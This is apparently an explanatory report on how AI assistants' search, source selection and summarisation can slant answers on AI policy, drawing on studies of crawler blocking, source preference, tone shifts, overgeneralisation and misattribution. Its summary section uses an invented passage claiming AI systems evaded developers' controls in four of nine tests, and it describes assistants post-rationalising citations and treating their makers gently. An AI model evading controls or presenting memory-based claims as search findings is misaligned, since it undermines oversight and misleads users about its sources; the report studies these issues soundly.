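If questions about AI follow this pattern, much of what assistants read will come from official pages. These pages are useful for finding out what a law requires, but less so for judging whether it is wise, because a government's website usually presents that government's case.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) draws on a sample of news articles about AI risk, including 836 from Forbes, 803 from The Guardian and 593 from Fortune. Eighteen American outlets supplied 48 percent of the articles and four British newspapers another 12 percent. Seven business titles, among them Forbes, Fortune, Business Insider and CNBC, accounted for about a quarter. Business reporters may cover warnings thoroughly, but they write for readers interested in companies and markets, so they might give less room to arguments about democratic control or workers' rights.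 The sample shows how much each outlet published, which is only a rough guide to what an assistant would find near the top of its search results.

### Pages that assistants may not read

An assistant cannot use a relevant article that it cannot open. Publishers can use a file called robots.txt to specify which crawlers may fetch their pages, but compliance is voluntary. OpenAI uses GPTBot to collect training text and OAI-SearchBot for ChatGPT's live search, and a publisher can block either one without blocking the other.

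Many publishers block both training and retrieval crawlers. *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that 79 percent of almost 100 leading British and American news sites block at least one training crawler, and 71 percent block at least one crawler for retrieval or live search. When a block keeps an article out of the training text, the article may also be missing from the search results.

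Assistants differ in which sites they can access. According to Search Engine Journal, 49 percent of the sites in a study by the marketing firm BuzzStream blocked OAI-SearchBot, but 17 percent blocked Perplexity-User, which fetches pages when a Perplexity user asks for them. Two people could ask different assistants the same question about AI regulation and get answers based on different newspapers.

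Some publishers leave search open. FT Strategies' *robots.txt as strategic intent* covers 70 large publishers, of which 39 fully block GPTBot and 16 fully block OAI-SearchBot. At least 23 therefore fully block GPTBot but leave some or all of their pages open to ChatGPT's search. For these publishers, search has a real chance of supplying reporting that was missing from the model's training data.

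Blocking also changes the quality of the pages an assistant can still read. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) examined thousands of sites that an independent organisation had rated for reliability. Among those with a robots.txt file, 60 percent of the reputable news sites completely blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1 percent of the misinformation sites. The figure for reputable sites had been 23 percent in September 2023. AI companies and campaign groups generally want people to read their pages, so they have less reason to block crawlers than a newspaper that depends on subscriptions and advertising. As more newspapers block crawlers, an assistant may rely more on the parties to the dispute and less on reporters who question them. It can still learn about a blocked article from an open page that summarises it, but only second-hand.

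The rules for AI crawlers keep changing. Reuters and Time now block them by default and admit only those they have approved (Southern, 2026, *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers*). In October 2026, AI companies promised to honour a single standard instruction, so that publishers would not need a separate command for every crawler, according to CNA's *AI giants promise publishers new way to block some scraping* (2026). That would make blocking easier for small publishers but would not stop undeclared crawlers, which Digiday's *Media Briefing* describes as a much larger trade than declared ones and largely outside meaningful oversight.

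Licensing deals give some assistants access to publishers' reporting. Digiday's *A timeline of the major deals between publishers and AI tech companies* records an April 2025 agreement that lets ChatGPT show summaries, quotes and links from The Washington Post in response to relevant questions. OpenAI signed a similar deal with The Guardian in February 2025. The two papers supplied 10.5 percent of the articles on AI risk in the news sample, so the deals could noticeably affect what ChatGPT can quote on the subject. They also make OpenAI a business partner of newspapers that report on it, which is a conflict of interest, though not evidence that either paper has softened its coverage.

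The Post's agreement does not mention training, and The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) reports that training is fading from such deals. If publishers increasingly sell access to their text for use in answers but withhold it from training, models will depend more on search for professional reporting about AI. Large publishers will get these contracts more easily than small magazines or local papers.

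### Machine-written pages

Language models wrote or edited some of the pages that remain open. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that by August 2026, about 24 percent of pages contained text that AI had written or edited, and that this share had been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. The estimates are based on 5.1 million pages collected between 2019 and 2026 and are corrected for errors in the software that detects AI text.

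The share of machine-written pages varies with how central a site is in the web's network of links. It was 11.6 percent on the most central sites, a group that includes Wikimedia and the European Union, and 27.5 percent on the least central, which include small businesses and personal sites. A search engine that favours well-linked sites should therefore return fewer machine-written pages, but also fewer pages from the least central sites, which may be the only places a minority view appears.

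Allaham and Diakopoulos ran the text of 19,154 pages cited by AI assistants through a detector and classed about 16 percent as AI-generated. The share was 27.8 percent for Copilot, 14.7 percent for Gemini, 9.4 percent for Perplexity and 7.3 percent for ChatGPT. The true figures may be higher, because the detector missed about 31 percent of test articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated material. Almost all the pages classed as AI-generated came from outside the 25 most-cited sites.

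An assistant's own queries may make machine-written pages easier to find. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, had a model rewrite human documents without changing their meaning, then compared how keyword systems ranked the two versions. The systems ranked the human documents higher when people wrote the queries, but ranked the machine-written versions higher when a model had rephrased the queries, because the wording then matched more closely. Earlier studies cited in the paper found that embedding-based systems also rank machine-written text higher. Amani and colleagues found that most words in an assistant's first query come from the user, so the effect may be smaller in practice.

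A page written by a similar model can look like independent confirmation of a model's slant. Suppose a website publishes a model-written article that puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent, the models' typical answer in Kauk's study. An assistant that finds the article then has an apparently outside source to cite for its own prior. Nobody has measured how often this happens on AI topics. The share of machine-written pages can't measure it, because it includes pages on which people used AI to polish their own arguments.

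### Up to date but one-sided

Search can bring an answer up to date without making it more balanced. A model whose training ended in 2025 might say that the heads of AI companies oppose government power to halt development. One report of Amodei's November 2026 request would correct that. But a page of results can contain only new articles and still omit a view. Damião and colleagues collected search results within days of each vote, when current material was plentiful, and the results still leaned to one side.

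A preference for new pages can make results less balanced, because some people make news whenever they state an opinion. Three of the six positions on the sample list came from such people: one from Amodei, one from Altman and Brockman, and one from Trump. The argument that the public should have a say in the rules has no spokesman that prominent, and its best statement may be an essay several years old. Assistants often add dates to their later queries, which would push that essay further down the results.

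Licensing deals may strengthen this preference for news. The French news agency AFP gives Mistral's assistant, Le Chat, access to 2,300 stories a day, according to Digiday. These stories are very useful for checking whether a bill has passed, but less useful for finding the reasoning behind it.

A test of search should therefore score facts and viewpoints separately. Suppose an answer from memory contains two outdated facts and states three of the six positions. Search might correct both facts but still leave out three positions, and a test that counted only errors would record a complete success. A developer could also have the assistant run two searches, one limited to the past month for events and one with no date limit for arguments.

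## Which sources the model prefers

After a search, the model selects which results to use, and the results usually show their sources. Source preference is a tendency to select material from some sites or publishers over others when the content is equivalent. It can slant the model's answers on contested questions, because different kinds of publisher tend to hold different views. If the case for licensing AI developers appears mainly on sites that a model tends not to use, the model may leave it out even when the search has found it.

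### Relevance before quality

Early research on which texts influence models' answers left out the publishers' names. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected questions on which web pages disagree, such as "is aspartame linked to cancer?" They searched Google for pages on both sides and took the most relevant passage from each page. They gave a model one passage that answered yes and one that answered no, and told it to answer using only that text. A passage's win rate is the share of these trials in which the model gave that passage's answer. For example, if a passage is paired with five opposing passages, once in each order, and the model gives its answer in seven of the ten trials, its win rate is 70 percent.

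Wan and colleagues then edited the passages to see what changed the win rate. Adding a first line that said the text was about the question, and quoted the question, raised it substantially. Adding more information or scientific references, or making the tone more confident, had no effect or lowered it. People look for some of these last features when they judge a text's credibility, so the models' choices reflected different standards.

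A page that repeats the user's question in its heading would have done well in this test, whatever the quality of its argument. Campaign groups and companies can easily write such pages, while law journals rarely publish them. However, the models tested included Llama 2 and an early GPT-4, and developers have since trained newer models to work with search results. The passages came without web addresses, so the test couldn't show whether it matters who published them.

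### Governments, newspapers and individuals

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, took up that question with 13 openly released models. They asked about people, buildings and events that don't exist, so the models had no answers from training to fall back on. The context contained two tables that differed in a single fact, such as a person's nationality. Each table could carry the name of an invented source, which was a government agency, a newspaper, a private individual or a social media user. Their measure compares the model's probability for answer $A$ with and without the names:

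$$\text{SP} = P(A \mid \text{sources named}) - P(A \mid \text{no sources named}).$$

Suppose a model gives $A$ a probability of 0.50 when neither table has a source, and 0.62 when a government agency supports $A$ and a social media user supports the alternative. Adding the sources then raises the probability of $A$ by 12 percentage points.

Overall, the models preferred government sources most and newspapers second, ahead of individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both government and newspapers above both individuals and social media users. All 13 tended to side with newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers. An academic title helped a private individual only slightly. When Schuster and colleagues let the models reply that the question couldn't be answered, most still usually picked a side, and 11 of the 13 ranked the sources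 in the same order as when forced to choose.

Repetition could reverse this ranking. When the same social media user's table appeared twice, every model preferred it to the government's single table, and the measure shifted by 30 points on average. Two copies from two different users shifted it by 34 points. But when a single table carried both users' names, the measure shifted by only 6 points and the models still preferred the government's table. The number of copies affected the models far more than the number of people who vouched for the claim.

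Many websites may reprint the same press release or news agency report. If several copies reach the model's context, the model may give them more weight than a single original article that disagrees. Schuster and colleagues told models to assess the credibility of the sources and ignore simple repetition. This helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Retraining a small Gemma model, combined with a prompt about credibility, reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2 percent and kept at least 72.5 percent of the original preference. Deleting duplicates would be simpler, but a crude filter might also discard one of two articles by reporters who worked independently, and their agreement is real evidence.

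### The same story under another name

Real publishers have reputations that invented ones lack. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026, *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*) tested 12 models from six providers using the names of real news outlets, research journals and conferences, and online shops. They had a language model write two versions of the same news story, attached a different outlet's name to each, and asked the models which version better met journalistic standards. For research they used two paraphrases of the same abstract, and for products they used the same description twice. They varied the pairings and the order, so a model that judged only the content would have chosen each source about half the time.

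Several models had strong preferences, and these models largely agreed with one another. Larger models usually had stronger preferences than smaller ones from the same company. News outlets produced wider differences than journals or shops did. The preferences also depended on the subject. *The New England Journal of Medicine* won 96 percent of its comparisons when the papers were medical, but 19 percent when they were about computer vision.

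Khan and colleagues then used real articles about 3,855 news events from AllSides, a site that presents coverage from the left, centre and right side by side. For each event, the model received one article of each kind and chose which it would publish. The researchers ran the test with the outlets' names hidden, shown, and swapped between articles. In another version, they told the model not to be swayed by preconceived notions about news sources and to focus on the article's quality.

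Showing the outlets' names substantially changed which stories the models chose, and swapping the names noticeably shifted those choices. Most models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and would still select a right-leaning story if it carried one of those outlets' names. Telling the models to ignore preconceptions had little effect and sometimes increased the preference.

The models were more likely to select a story when it carried a left-leaning outlet's name, but this doesn't prove that they preferred left-wing politics. The outlets in the wider study ranged from Reuters and BBC News to Breitbart and The Epoch Times, so the models might have been selecting for reliability, accurately or not. Whatever the reason, when an outlet's name changes which story a model selects, it also changes which political viewpoint reaches the user.

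To test whether models trust the outlets whose names appear most often near words of praise in their training text, Khan and colleagues searched ten widely used collections of pretraining text. They counted the documents that contained both an outlet's name and the phrase "journalistic standards". The counts didn't explain the models' rankings of the outlets. Fox News had a high count and a low rank, while CNN and the BBC had low counts and high ranks.

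Repeating a publisher's name in the training text won't necessarily make a model trust that publisher. But the test was crude, because it counted a document that accuses an outlet of having no journalistic standards the same as one that praises it. Models could still have learned each outlet's reputation from what the text said about it. The researchers also had to use public collections as a substitute for the companies' own training data, which is mostly private.

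Some of the preference may come from post-training. Khan and colleagues compared two models with the same pretraining, Meta's instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 (8B) and a version that DeepSeek fine-tuned on examples from its own reasoning model. The two models had markedly different preferences.

Asking a model which sources it trusts is a poor way to find out. Wan and colleagues found that models' ratings of how convincing a passage was had little relation to its win rate. Schuster and colleagues compared what models said about credibility with how they resolved conflicts, and the preference reversed in 38 of 195 comparisons. When Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 Mini directly, it appeared to favour news accounts with fewer followers, but it gave more weight to higher follower counts when it chose between articles. A company that wants to know which publishers its assistant favours on AI policy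 would have to observe its choices between sources.

### Twelve agents in live search

In an ordinary search, an assistant may keep choosing one hotel site because it has better hotels, not because of the site's name. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, found a way to account for such differences in what sources offer. They gave 4,822 requests for products, hotels and research papers to 12 agents (models that search and select results by themselves). Each search returned up to ten results with a title, a snippet and a web address. The agents could select any number of results or search again, but they couldn't open the pages.

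A separate model, which couldn't see the sources, judged which of the user's requirements each result met. Two results from different sites that met exactly the same requirements formed a *matched pair*. For example, suppose a user asks for waterproof boots in size 10 for under $100. An Amazon result and a Walmart result match if both show the right size and waterproofing but no price. An eBay result that shows only the size matches neither. Because a result's position in the list affects whether a model picks it, the researchers showed each list in every rotation and compared the two results when each was at the same position. The agent could select one result, both or neither, and selecting both or neither counted as a tie.

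Simply counting wins would be misleading, because a site that mostly met unpopular opponents would look better than it was. Song and colleagues used a Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors who haven't all faced the same opponents. It gives every site a strength $w$ and finds the set of strengths that best fits all the comparisons together. The chance that an agent selects only the result from site $i$ when it is paired with one from site $j$ is

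$$P(\text{only } i) = \frac{w_i}{w_i + w_j + \nu\sqrt{w_i w_j}},$$

where $\nu$ sets how common ties are. An average site has a strength of 1. A site's preference score is how much more often the agent would select its result than an equally suitable one from an average site:

$$\tau_i = \frac{w_i - 1}{w_i + 1 + \nu\sqrt{w_i}}.$$

As an invented example, suppose $\nu = 2$ and one site has a strength of 4. Against an average site, the agent selects only the strong site's result in 4/9 of comparisons, only the other result in 1/9, and ties the two in 4/9. The strong site's score is the difference between the first two fractions, 3/9, or 33 points. A site with a strength of 1/4 has a score of −33 points. In comparisons between these two sites, the agent selects only the strong site's result 64 percent of the time and only the weak site's 4 percent, even though the results are equally suitable.

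All 12 agents preferred some sites and avoided others in each type of search, and they mostly agreed on which. The requests for papers come closest to AI topics, since the examples Song and colleagues give are about machine learning. These are the lowest and highest preference scores among the 12 agents for six sites in that search, in percentage points:

| Site | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
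| ACL Anthology (papers on language technology) | +16 | +47 |
| arXiv (papers, mostly before peer review) | +16 | +34 |
| US National Institutes of Health | +2 | +21 |
| Medium (blogs) | −26 | −5 |
| YouTube | −34 | −10 |
| Reddit | −38 | −21 |

A librarian looking for research papers would probably have similar preferences. But an argument about AI policy may first appear in a blog post or a forum, and an agent with the same preferences might miss it. Scores for individual blogs also varied between agents. For example, eugeneyan.com scored +21 with Llama 4 Scout and −37 with GPT-5.4 nano.

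Song and colleagues next compared pairs of results in which one met every requirement the other met, plus one more. They counted only cases in which the agent selected exactly one of the two. When the worse result came from a preferred site and the better one from an avoided site, the agent selected the worse one 68 percent of the time (the median across agents and types of search). The figure was 2 percent when the sites were reversed and 19 percent when both sites were neutral.

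Agents' avoidance of some sites affected their choices more than their preference for others. Most agents were more likely to pick a less suitable result from a neutral site over a better one from an avoided site than to pick a less suitable result from a preferred site over a better one from a neutral site. In product searches, GPT-5.6 Luna picked the less suitable result 78 percent of the time in the first case and 30 percent in the second. On a policy question, a view that appears mostly on avoided sites might therefore be hurt more than a view on preferred sites would be helped.

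The judge saw only titles and snippets, so results that looked equally suitable might have differed in ways it didn't measure. Song and colleagues therefore tested the effect of the names themselves by hiding the web addresses and site names in the same lists of results, and the preferences weakened. Restoring the addresses and names raised the average score of preferred sites by 5.8 points and lowered that of avoided sites by 5.9. For nine of the 11 models in this test, the address alone accounted for over 80 percent of the change.

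The researchers also swapped the addresses of two matched results without changing their text. In searches for papers, models selected the same result 8.8 to 21.4 percentage points more often with a preferred address than with an avoided one. The largest effect was in product searches, where Llama 4 Maverick chose a product 82 percent of the time with a preferred address and 18 percent with an avoided one.

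Song and colleagues used more recent models than Khan and colleagues, but neither study included the largest models now on sale. There is little reason to expect progress alone to remove the problem, since preferences were generally stronger in larger models in the first study and in newer Llama and Qwen models in the second.

### Two routes to a preference

A developer can create a source preference even when rewarding only good choices. Song and colleagues trained three models with direct preference optimisation, a post-training method that shows a model a better and a worse response and makes the better one more likely. Each response selected one of two products, and the better response always selected the one that met more of the user's requirements. The researchers labelled the products with the names of invented shops, such as "Kelto" and "Varnis". In one version of the training data,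 the first shop's label was on the better product 80 percent of the time.

The researchers then tested the models on equally suitable products. Before training, the models had chosen the first shop about half the time, and afterwards they chose it 70 to 75 percent of the time. When the shop's label had been on the better product in only 20 percent of the training pairs, they chose it 25 to 29 percent of the time. When it had been on the better product in half the pairs, they chose it about 50 percent of the time. The models had learned to judge quality by the shop's name.

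The same might happen with AI policy. Suppose human raters reward careful answers, and the most careful answers in the training examples usually cite think tanks. The model could learn to favour think tanks even when a trade union's report is just as careful. Nobody would have intended this, and someone who inspected the individual ratings would find nothing wrong with them.

Balancing the examples can also weaken an existing preference. Before training, the three models chose Amazon over eBay, Etsy and AliExpress 54 to 63 percent of the time when the products were equally suitable. After training on data in which each side had the better product equally often, they chose Amazon 50 to 52 percent of the time. These experiments show how a preference can arise, but today's assistants may have acquired theirs differently.

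The model may also rely on its own assumptions about a source during the search, when a result lacks information it needs. One user in the study wanted a child's Star Wars outfit for under $50, and neither snippet gave a price. The agent chose the Walmart result partly because of "typical Walmart pricing".

### Prompts that fail and prompts that work

Song and colleagues tested three ways to stop five models from guessing the missing price. They added the same suitable price to both products, told the model that the web address was unrelated to price, or told it that the avoided shop was usually cheap. The table gives the share of trials in which each model chose the preferred shop, first without any of these changes and then with each one.

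| Model | No change | Same price added | Told that the address has no relation to price | Told that the avoided shop is usually cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 68.8% | 64.9% | 67.7% | 51.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.7% | 88.6% | 96.7% | 83.2% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 83.9% | 66.2% | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3.5 (27B) | 96.4% | 93.6% | 97.7% | 73.9% |
| Tulu 3 (8B) | 87.6% | 59.3% | 87.5% | 75.8% |

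This fits the failure of the fairness instruction in the AllSides test. In both studies, telling a model to disregard what it associates with a source changed almost nothing. Such an instruction gives the model nothing else to judge the article or product by, whereas supplying the missing fact or contradicting a specific assumption does. Khan and colleagues also found that models followed instructions about what to look for. When they told GPT-4.1 Nano to prioritise price among sellers on Amazon, it chose the cheapest offer 70 percent of the time, up from 48.4 percent.

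Neither remedy works reliably across models. Telling GPT-5.4 nano that the avoided shop was cheap brought it close to an even split, but Qwen3.5 still chose the preferred shop in about 94 percent of trials when the prices were identical. To use such a statement, the developer must know which source the model avoids, and the statement may be false. On AI policy, the equivalent would be an instruction such as "campaign groups are usually accurate". That would replace one preconception with another, and the user would never see it.

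Supplying missing information is easier to defend. If a model passes over an essay because the site is unfamiliar, the search tool could add the author's qualifications, the organisation's funding and a longer extract. It would have to do this for every result, including those from famous institutions, to avoid introducing a new bias. This might help with unfamiliar sources but would probably help less with those the model already treats as unreliable, and nobody has tested it on policy questions.

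Another option is to hide the sources. An assistant could choose pages from their text alone, with the names restored before it writes its answer and citations. Hiding only the address might help, because the address alone produced most of the effect in the live searches. But hiding the sources would also remove useful information, such as that a favourable review of a company's safety policy came from the company itself, or that a surprising claim came from a site known for hoaxes. The model might also still identify a publisher from its style or from names in the text.

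Blind selection seems best suited to finding viewpoints. An assistant could first collect positions without seeing who published them, then use the publishers' names to check facts and identify conflicts of interest. A publisher's reputation would then affect which claims the assistant accepts, but not which arguments it considers.

### When the source should count

A reader who ignored sources entirely would be easy to fool. Suppose two sites disagree about the date on which a law takes effect. One site is right 90 percent of the time and the other 60 percent. If their errors are independent, exactly one of them is right and nothing else favours either date, the odds that the better site is right are

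$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.4}{0.1 \times 0.6} = 6,$$

or six to one. A model that gave the two sites equal credit would be wasting good evidence.

In the live searches, too, the models tended to prefer sites whose results met more of the users' requirements on average, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.78 among the 20 sites each model saw most often. An agent that sees only a short snippet has some reason to rely on a site's general record, but much less when the snippets show that the other result is better. Even then, the agents chose the less suitable result from a preferred site about two-thirds of the time.

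A source's reputation should count for more when it reports facts than when it makes arguments. A newspaper's record of accuracy is good evidence that it has quoted a bill correctly. It is much weaker evidence that the reasons for the bill are sound, because a reader can examine those wherever they appear. A model that trusts a publisher's opinions because it trusts the publisher's facts will give established institutions an unearned advantage.

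Schuster and colleagues argue that trust in institutions is generally good, but point out that companies can lobby and capture institutions, and that people with little power are sometimes more credible than the official account. Governments and developers are both parties to the dispute over AI regulation. OpenAI is the best source on what it proposes, but a sensible assistant wouldn't rely on it alone to judge whether the proposal would protect the public. The results for *The New England Journal of Medicine* show that models can adjust their preferences to the subject, but these experiments didn't test whether they also adjust for a conflict of interest.

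### Sources on AI questions

None of these four studies tested whether models favour AI developers, academic journals, newspapers or campaign groups on questions about AI policy. The ranking of invented sources suggests that official pages would rank high and individual critics low, but it had no category for companies or campaign groups. Finke and Casper found that some models treat their makers gently when discussing critical news, but that doesn't show whether a model would choose its maker's page over someone else's.

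The swap test would be easy to adapt. A researcher could take one argument for limits on AI training and one against, and write two versions of each. Each version would be attributed equally often to a developer, a journal, a newspaper and a campaign group. If a model used an argument more often under the journal's name than under the campaign group's, the difference would measure source preference. Comparing how often it used the two arguments under the same name would measure its preference between the views.

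The test should include some unexpected labels, such as a developer's name on the argument for limits. A model may treat a company's request for restrictions on itself as implausible, although the heads of leading AI companies have made such requests. The test should also cover models from several developers, and the labels for each model should include its own developer's name. It should measure whether the argument appears in the answer and how much space it gets.

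## How retrieved sources are summarised and cited

Suppose a search gives the model one good page supporting limits on AI training and another opposing them. The model still has to summarise both in a few paragraphs with links, and it can write a slanted answer even if it cites each page accurately.

### Two summaries of the same pages

Two short invented passages illustrate the problem. A safety researcher writes:

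> In our tests, AI systems evaded their developers' controls in four of nine cases. We do not know whether larger models would do so more often. Governments should require a licence to train large models, because a failure may be impossible to reverse.

An economist writes:

> We estimate that licensing would raise small firms' costs by about a fifth, although our figures come from one industry. Product-safety law already covers most harms from AI, but it may not cover a system that escapes its developer's control.

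The table gives two summaries that a model might write, with the author each sentence cites.

| Summary 1 | Cites | Summary 2 | Cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing would raise small firms' costs by about a fifth. | Economist | AI systems evaded their developers' controls in four of nine tests. | Researcher |
| Product-safety law already covers most harms from AI. | Economist | Governments should license the training of large models, because a failure may be impossible to reverse. | Researcher |
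| One researcher wants licences because she worries that a failure could be hard to reverse. | Researcher | Existing law may not cover a system that escapes its developer's control. | Economist |
| She admits she does not know whether larger models would evade controls more often. | Researcher | One economist claims that licences would raise small firms' costs, but his figures come from a single industry. | Economist |

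Both summaries cite each author twice and cover the same two viewpoints, the researcher's case for licences and the economist's objection about cost. But three of the four sentences in Summary 1 count against licences, while three of the four in Summary 2 count in their favour.

Much of the difference between the summaries comes from what they leave out. Summary 1 omits the test results, and Summary 2 omits the point that existing law covers most harms. Each also quotes a concession by the author it treats less favourably. The citations of the researcher in Summary 1 include her admission of uncertainty, so a summary can cite both authors equally often and still favour one.

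The wording adds to the slant. Summary 1 states the economist's estimate as a fact and drops his caveat, but presents the researcher's view as one person's worry and keeps her caveat. Summary 2 does the reverse. Summary 1 also softens "impossible to reverse" to "hard to reverse". The order matters too, because a reader who has just read two apparent facts may treat what follows as only an objection to them.

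A strict checker might reject the first sentence of Summary 1, since the economist only gave an estimate. Most of the other choices would pass any sentence-by-sentence check, because the slant shows only when a reader compares how the summary treats the two sides.

Every summary leaves something out, and some omissions could reflect good judgement. For example, a model could sensibly omit the researcher's tests if they were badly designed. So one lopsided summary proves little about a model. A better test would use many pairs of passages with equally good evidence and equally strong caveats, and swap which side each passage supports. If the model kept dropping caveats from passages supporting the same side, the quality of the passages couldn't explain it.

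### Changes in tone

*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) measures how often language models change a text's tone when they summarise it. Six models, most of them small, summarised 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from the American broadcasters NPR and CNN. GPT-4o-mini then labelled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The measure is the share of summaries whose label differs from the original's.

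| Model | Reviews with changed tone | Interviews with changed tone |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B) | 14.5% | 21.9% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 14.9% | 22.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 26.5% | 41.9% |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 27.8% | 45.9% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 34.5% | 26.2% |

The average of all twelve figures is 26.4 percent. UC San Diego's own article, *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, gives 26.5 percent as the share of reviews whose sentiment changed, but that figure combines reviews and interviews. The averages are about 22 percent for reviews and 30 percent for interviews.

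Most changes were mild. In the first version of the paper, which covered four of the models, Alessa and colleagues found that the most common change in reviews was from positive to neutral. In interviews it was from negative to neutral, which happened in 8.9 to 13.1 percent of cases, while changes from negative to positive happened in at most 0.7 percent. If models treat essays on AI in the same way, the summary of a warning is far more likely to become neutral than positive. A neutral summary could repeat every claim in the warning and still lose the urgency that its author considers the main point.

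The labels are a weak point. GPT-4o-mini's labels matched the star ratings for 92 percent of the 500 reviews the researchers checked. If its errors on a review and on the summary were independent, they alone would produce an apparent change in about 15 percent of cases, which is close to the lowest rates in the table. The errors are probably related, since both texts describe the same product, so the real effect of labelling mistakes should be smaller. A peer reviewer also objected that the study had no human summaries for comparison, and that a shift in tone can reflect reasonable editorial judgement. In their reply, Alessa and colleagues agreed that they had not shown whether models do worse than people.

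They also tested whether a change in tone affects what people do. Seventy participants read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or summaries of those reviews, then said whether they would buy the products. They said they would in 84 percent of cases after reading a summary and 52 percent after reading an original review. The paper's abstract describes this as "32% more likely", but the gap is 32 percentage points. The researchers deliberately chose summaries that wrongly turned a neutral or negative review positive. In the first version's figures, only about 4 percent of each model's review summaries did that. The experiment therefore shows how much a badly slanted summary can matter, but provides little evidence about the effect of a typical one.

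The direction of the change also depends on the material. In *Soft Deception by Design*, Quan and Shen found that AI summaries of hotel reviews were more positive than the reviews, especially for lower-rated hotels and those with few reviews. Their sample covered 905 hotels on TripAdvisor, according to slides by Holtz, who asked whether the result would hold under other measures of sentiment. With electronics reviews, the most common change was in the opposite direction. Neither result is enough to predict whether a model would make the case for AI regulation sound better or worse than it does in the original.

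Summaries can also favour the start of a text. Alessa and colleagues split each original text into thirds and used embeddings to compare each third with the summary. In 10.1 percent of cases, the summary was clearly closer to the first third than to the middle one. If an essay opens with a fair account of a view its author goes on to reject, the summary might give that view too much space.

When a model summarises many texts together, it may give too much weight to wording that several of them share. Zhai and Ching (2026) argue that AI summaries on Amazon over-represent fake reviews because these reviews resemble one another and a summariser picks out common themes. A summary might likewise over-represent an industry group whose members all repeat the same line about innovation, and reduce the arguments of critics who each make a different point to a vague phrase such as "some concerns".

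### Claims that lose their limits

A summary can also make a claim broader than it was in the source. For example, a summary of the survey of AI researchers about catastrophic risk that Kauk used for comparison could easily change "The median respondent said 5 percent" to "AI researchers put the risk at 5 percent", which hides how widely their answers varied.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured this kind of change in 4,900 summaries by ten models. The models summarised 200 abstracts from leading scientific and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. The researchers looked for three signs of a broad conclusion. The first was a general statement without a quantity, such as "parental warmth is protective". The second was the present tense, since "the drug helps patients" is a broader claim than "the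 drug helped the patients in this trial". The third was a recommendation to act.

When the researchers simply asked ChatGPT-4o to summarise 100 medical abstracts, 65 of the summaries contained a broad conclusion, compared with 20 of the original abstracts. Across all the models, the odds of a broad conclusion were about twice as high in a summary as in the original abstract. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 added broad conclusions in 26 to 73 percent of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. Summaries from GPT-3.5 Turbo and the three Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals.

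This study compared the models with experts who had summarised the same medical articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, although companies have since replaced the newest models tested, which dated from March 2025.

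A broad conclusion isn't always wrong, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the evidence would have justified it. They also did not test whether models drop qualifications from one side of a debate more than the other. But even a model that dropped them equally would not treat both sides fairly. If one author writes "this may happen, on limited evidence" and another writes "this will not happen", removing the qualifications changes only the first author's claim. A reader then sees two equally confident claims, and the more careful author appears to have overstated her case.

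### Misattributed news

Assistants also make plainer mistakes about who said what. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assess how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. The journalists worked in 14 languages. The EBU reports that 45 percent of answers had at least one significant issue, 31 percent had serious sourcing problems, and 20 percent had major inaccuracies.

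Sourcing problems include missing and misleading attributions, such as an answer that credits a false claim to a broadcaster. According to the EBU and BBC, 72 percent of Gemini's answers had a significant sourcing problem, compared with under 25 percent for each of the other three assistants. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that some answers also presented opinion or satire as fact. The share of answers about BBC news with significant issues fell from 51 percent in an earlier BBC study to 37 percent in the later one, so the assistants had improved within the year.

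Broadcasters compete with assistants for audiences, so they have an interest in finding faults. Newer models now run all four products. The study also measured errors, which can favour either side. But in a dispute over AI, presenting opinion as fact is a serious mistake even when each quotation is accurate. If an assistant repeats a columnist's claim that "regulation would hand China the lead" without attribution, the reader has no reason to look for someone who disagrees.

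### Support and cause

A citation shows, at most, that a page agrees with a statement, not that the statement came from that page. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation *correct* if the cited document supports the statement, and *faithful* only if the document also helped cause the model to write it.

For example, a model can state from its training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cite a retrieved page that agrees. The citation is correct, but the model would have given the same answer without the page. Wallat and colleagues call this *post-rationalisation*. Some systems do this by design, writing the answer first and then looking for documents that support it.

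A model can write a claim from memory and then cite a source that supports it. This does no harm when the question is about capital cities, but on AI policy it can make a prior look like a finding. A model that has learned to regard fears of extinction as exaggerated might say so from memory and cite the one search result that agrees. The reader sees a current article beside the statement and assumes that the search led to the statement, although the model might have written the same thing whatever the search returned.

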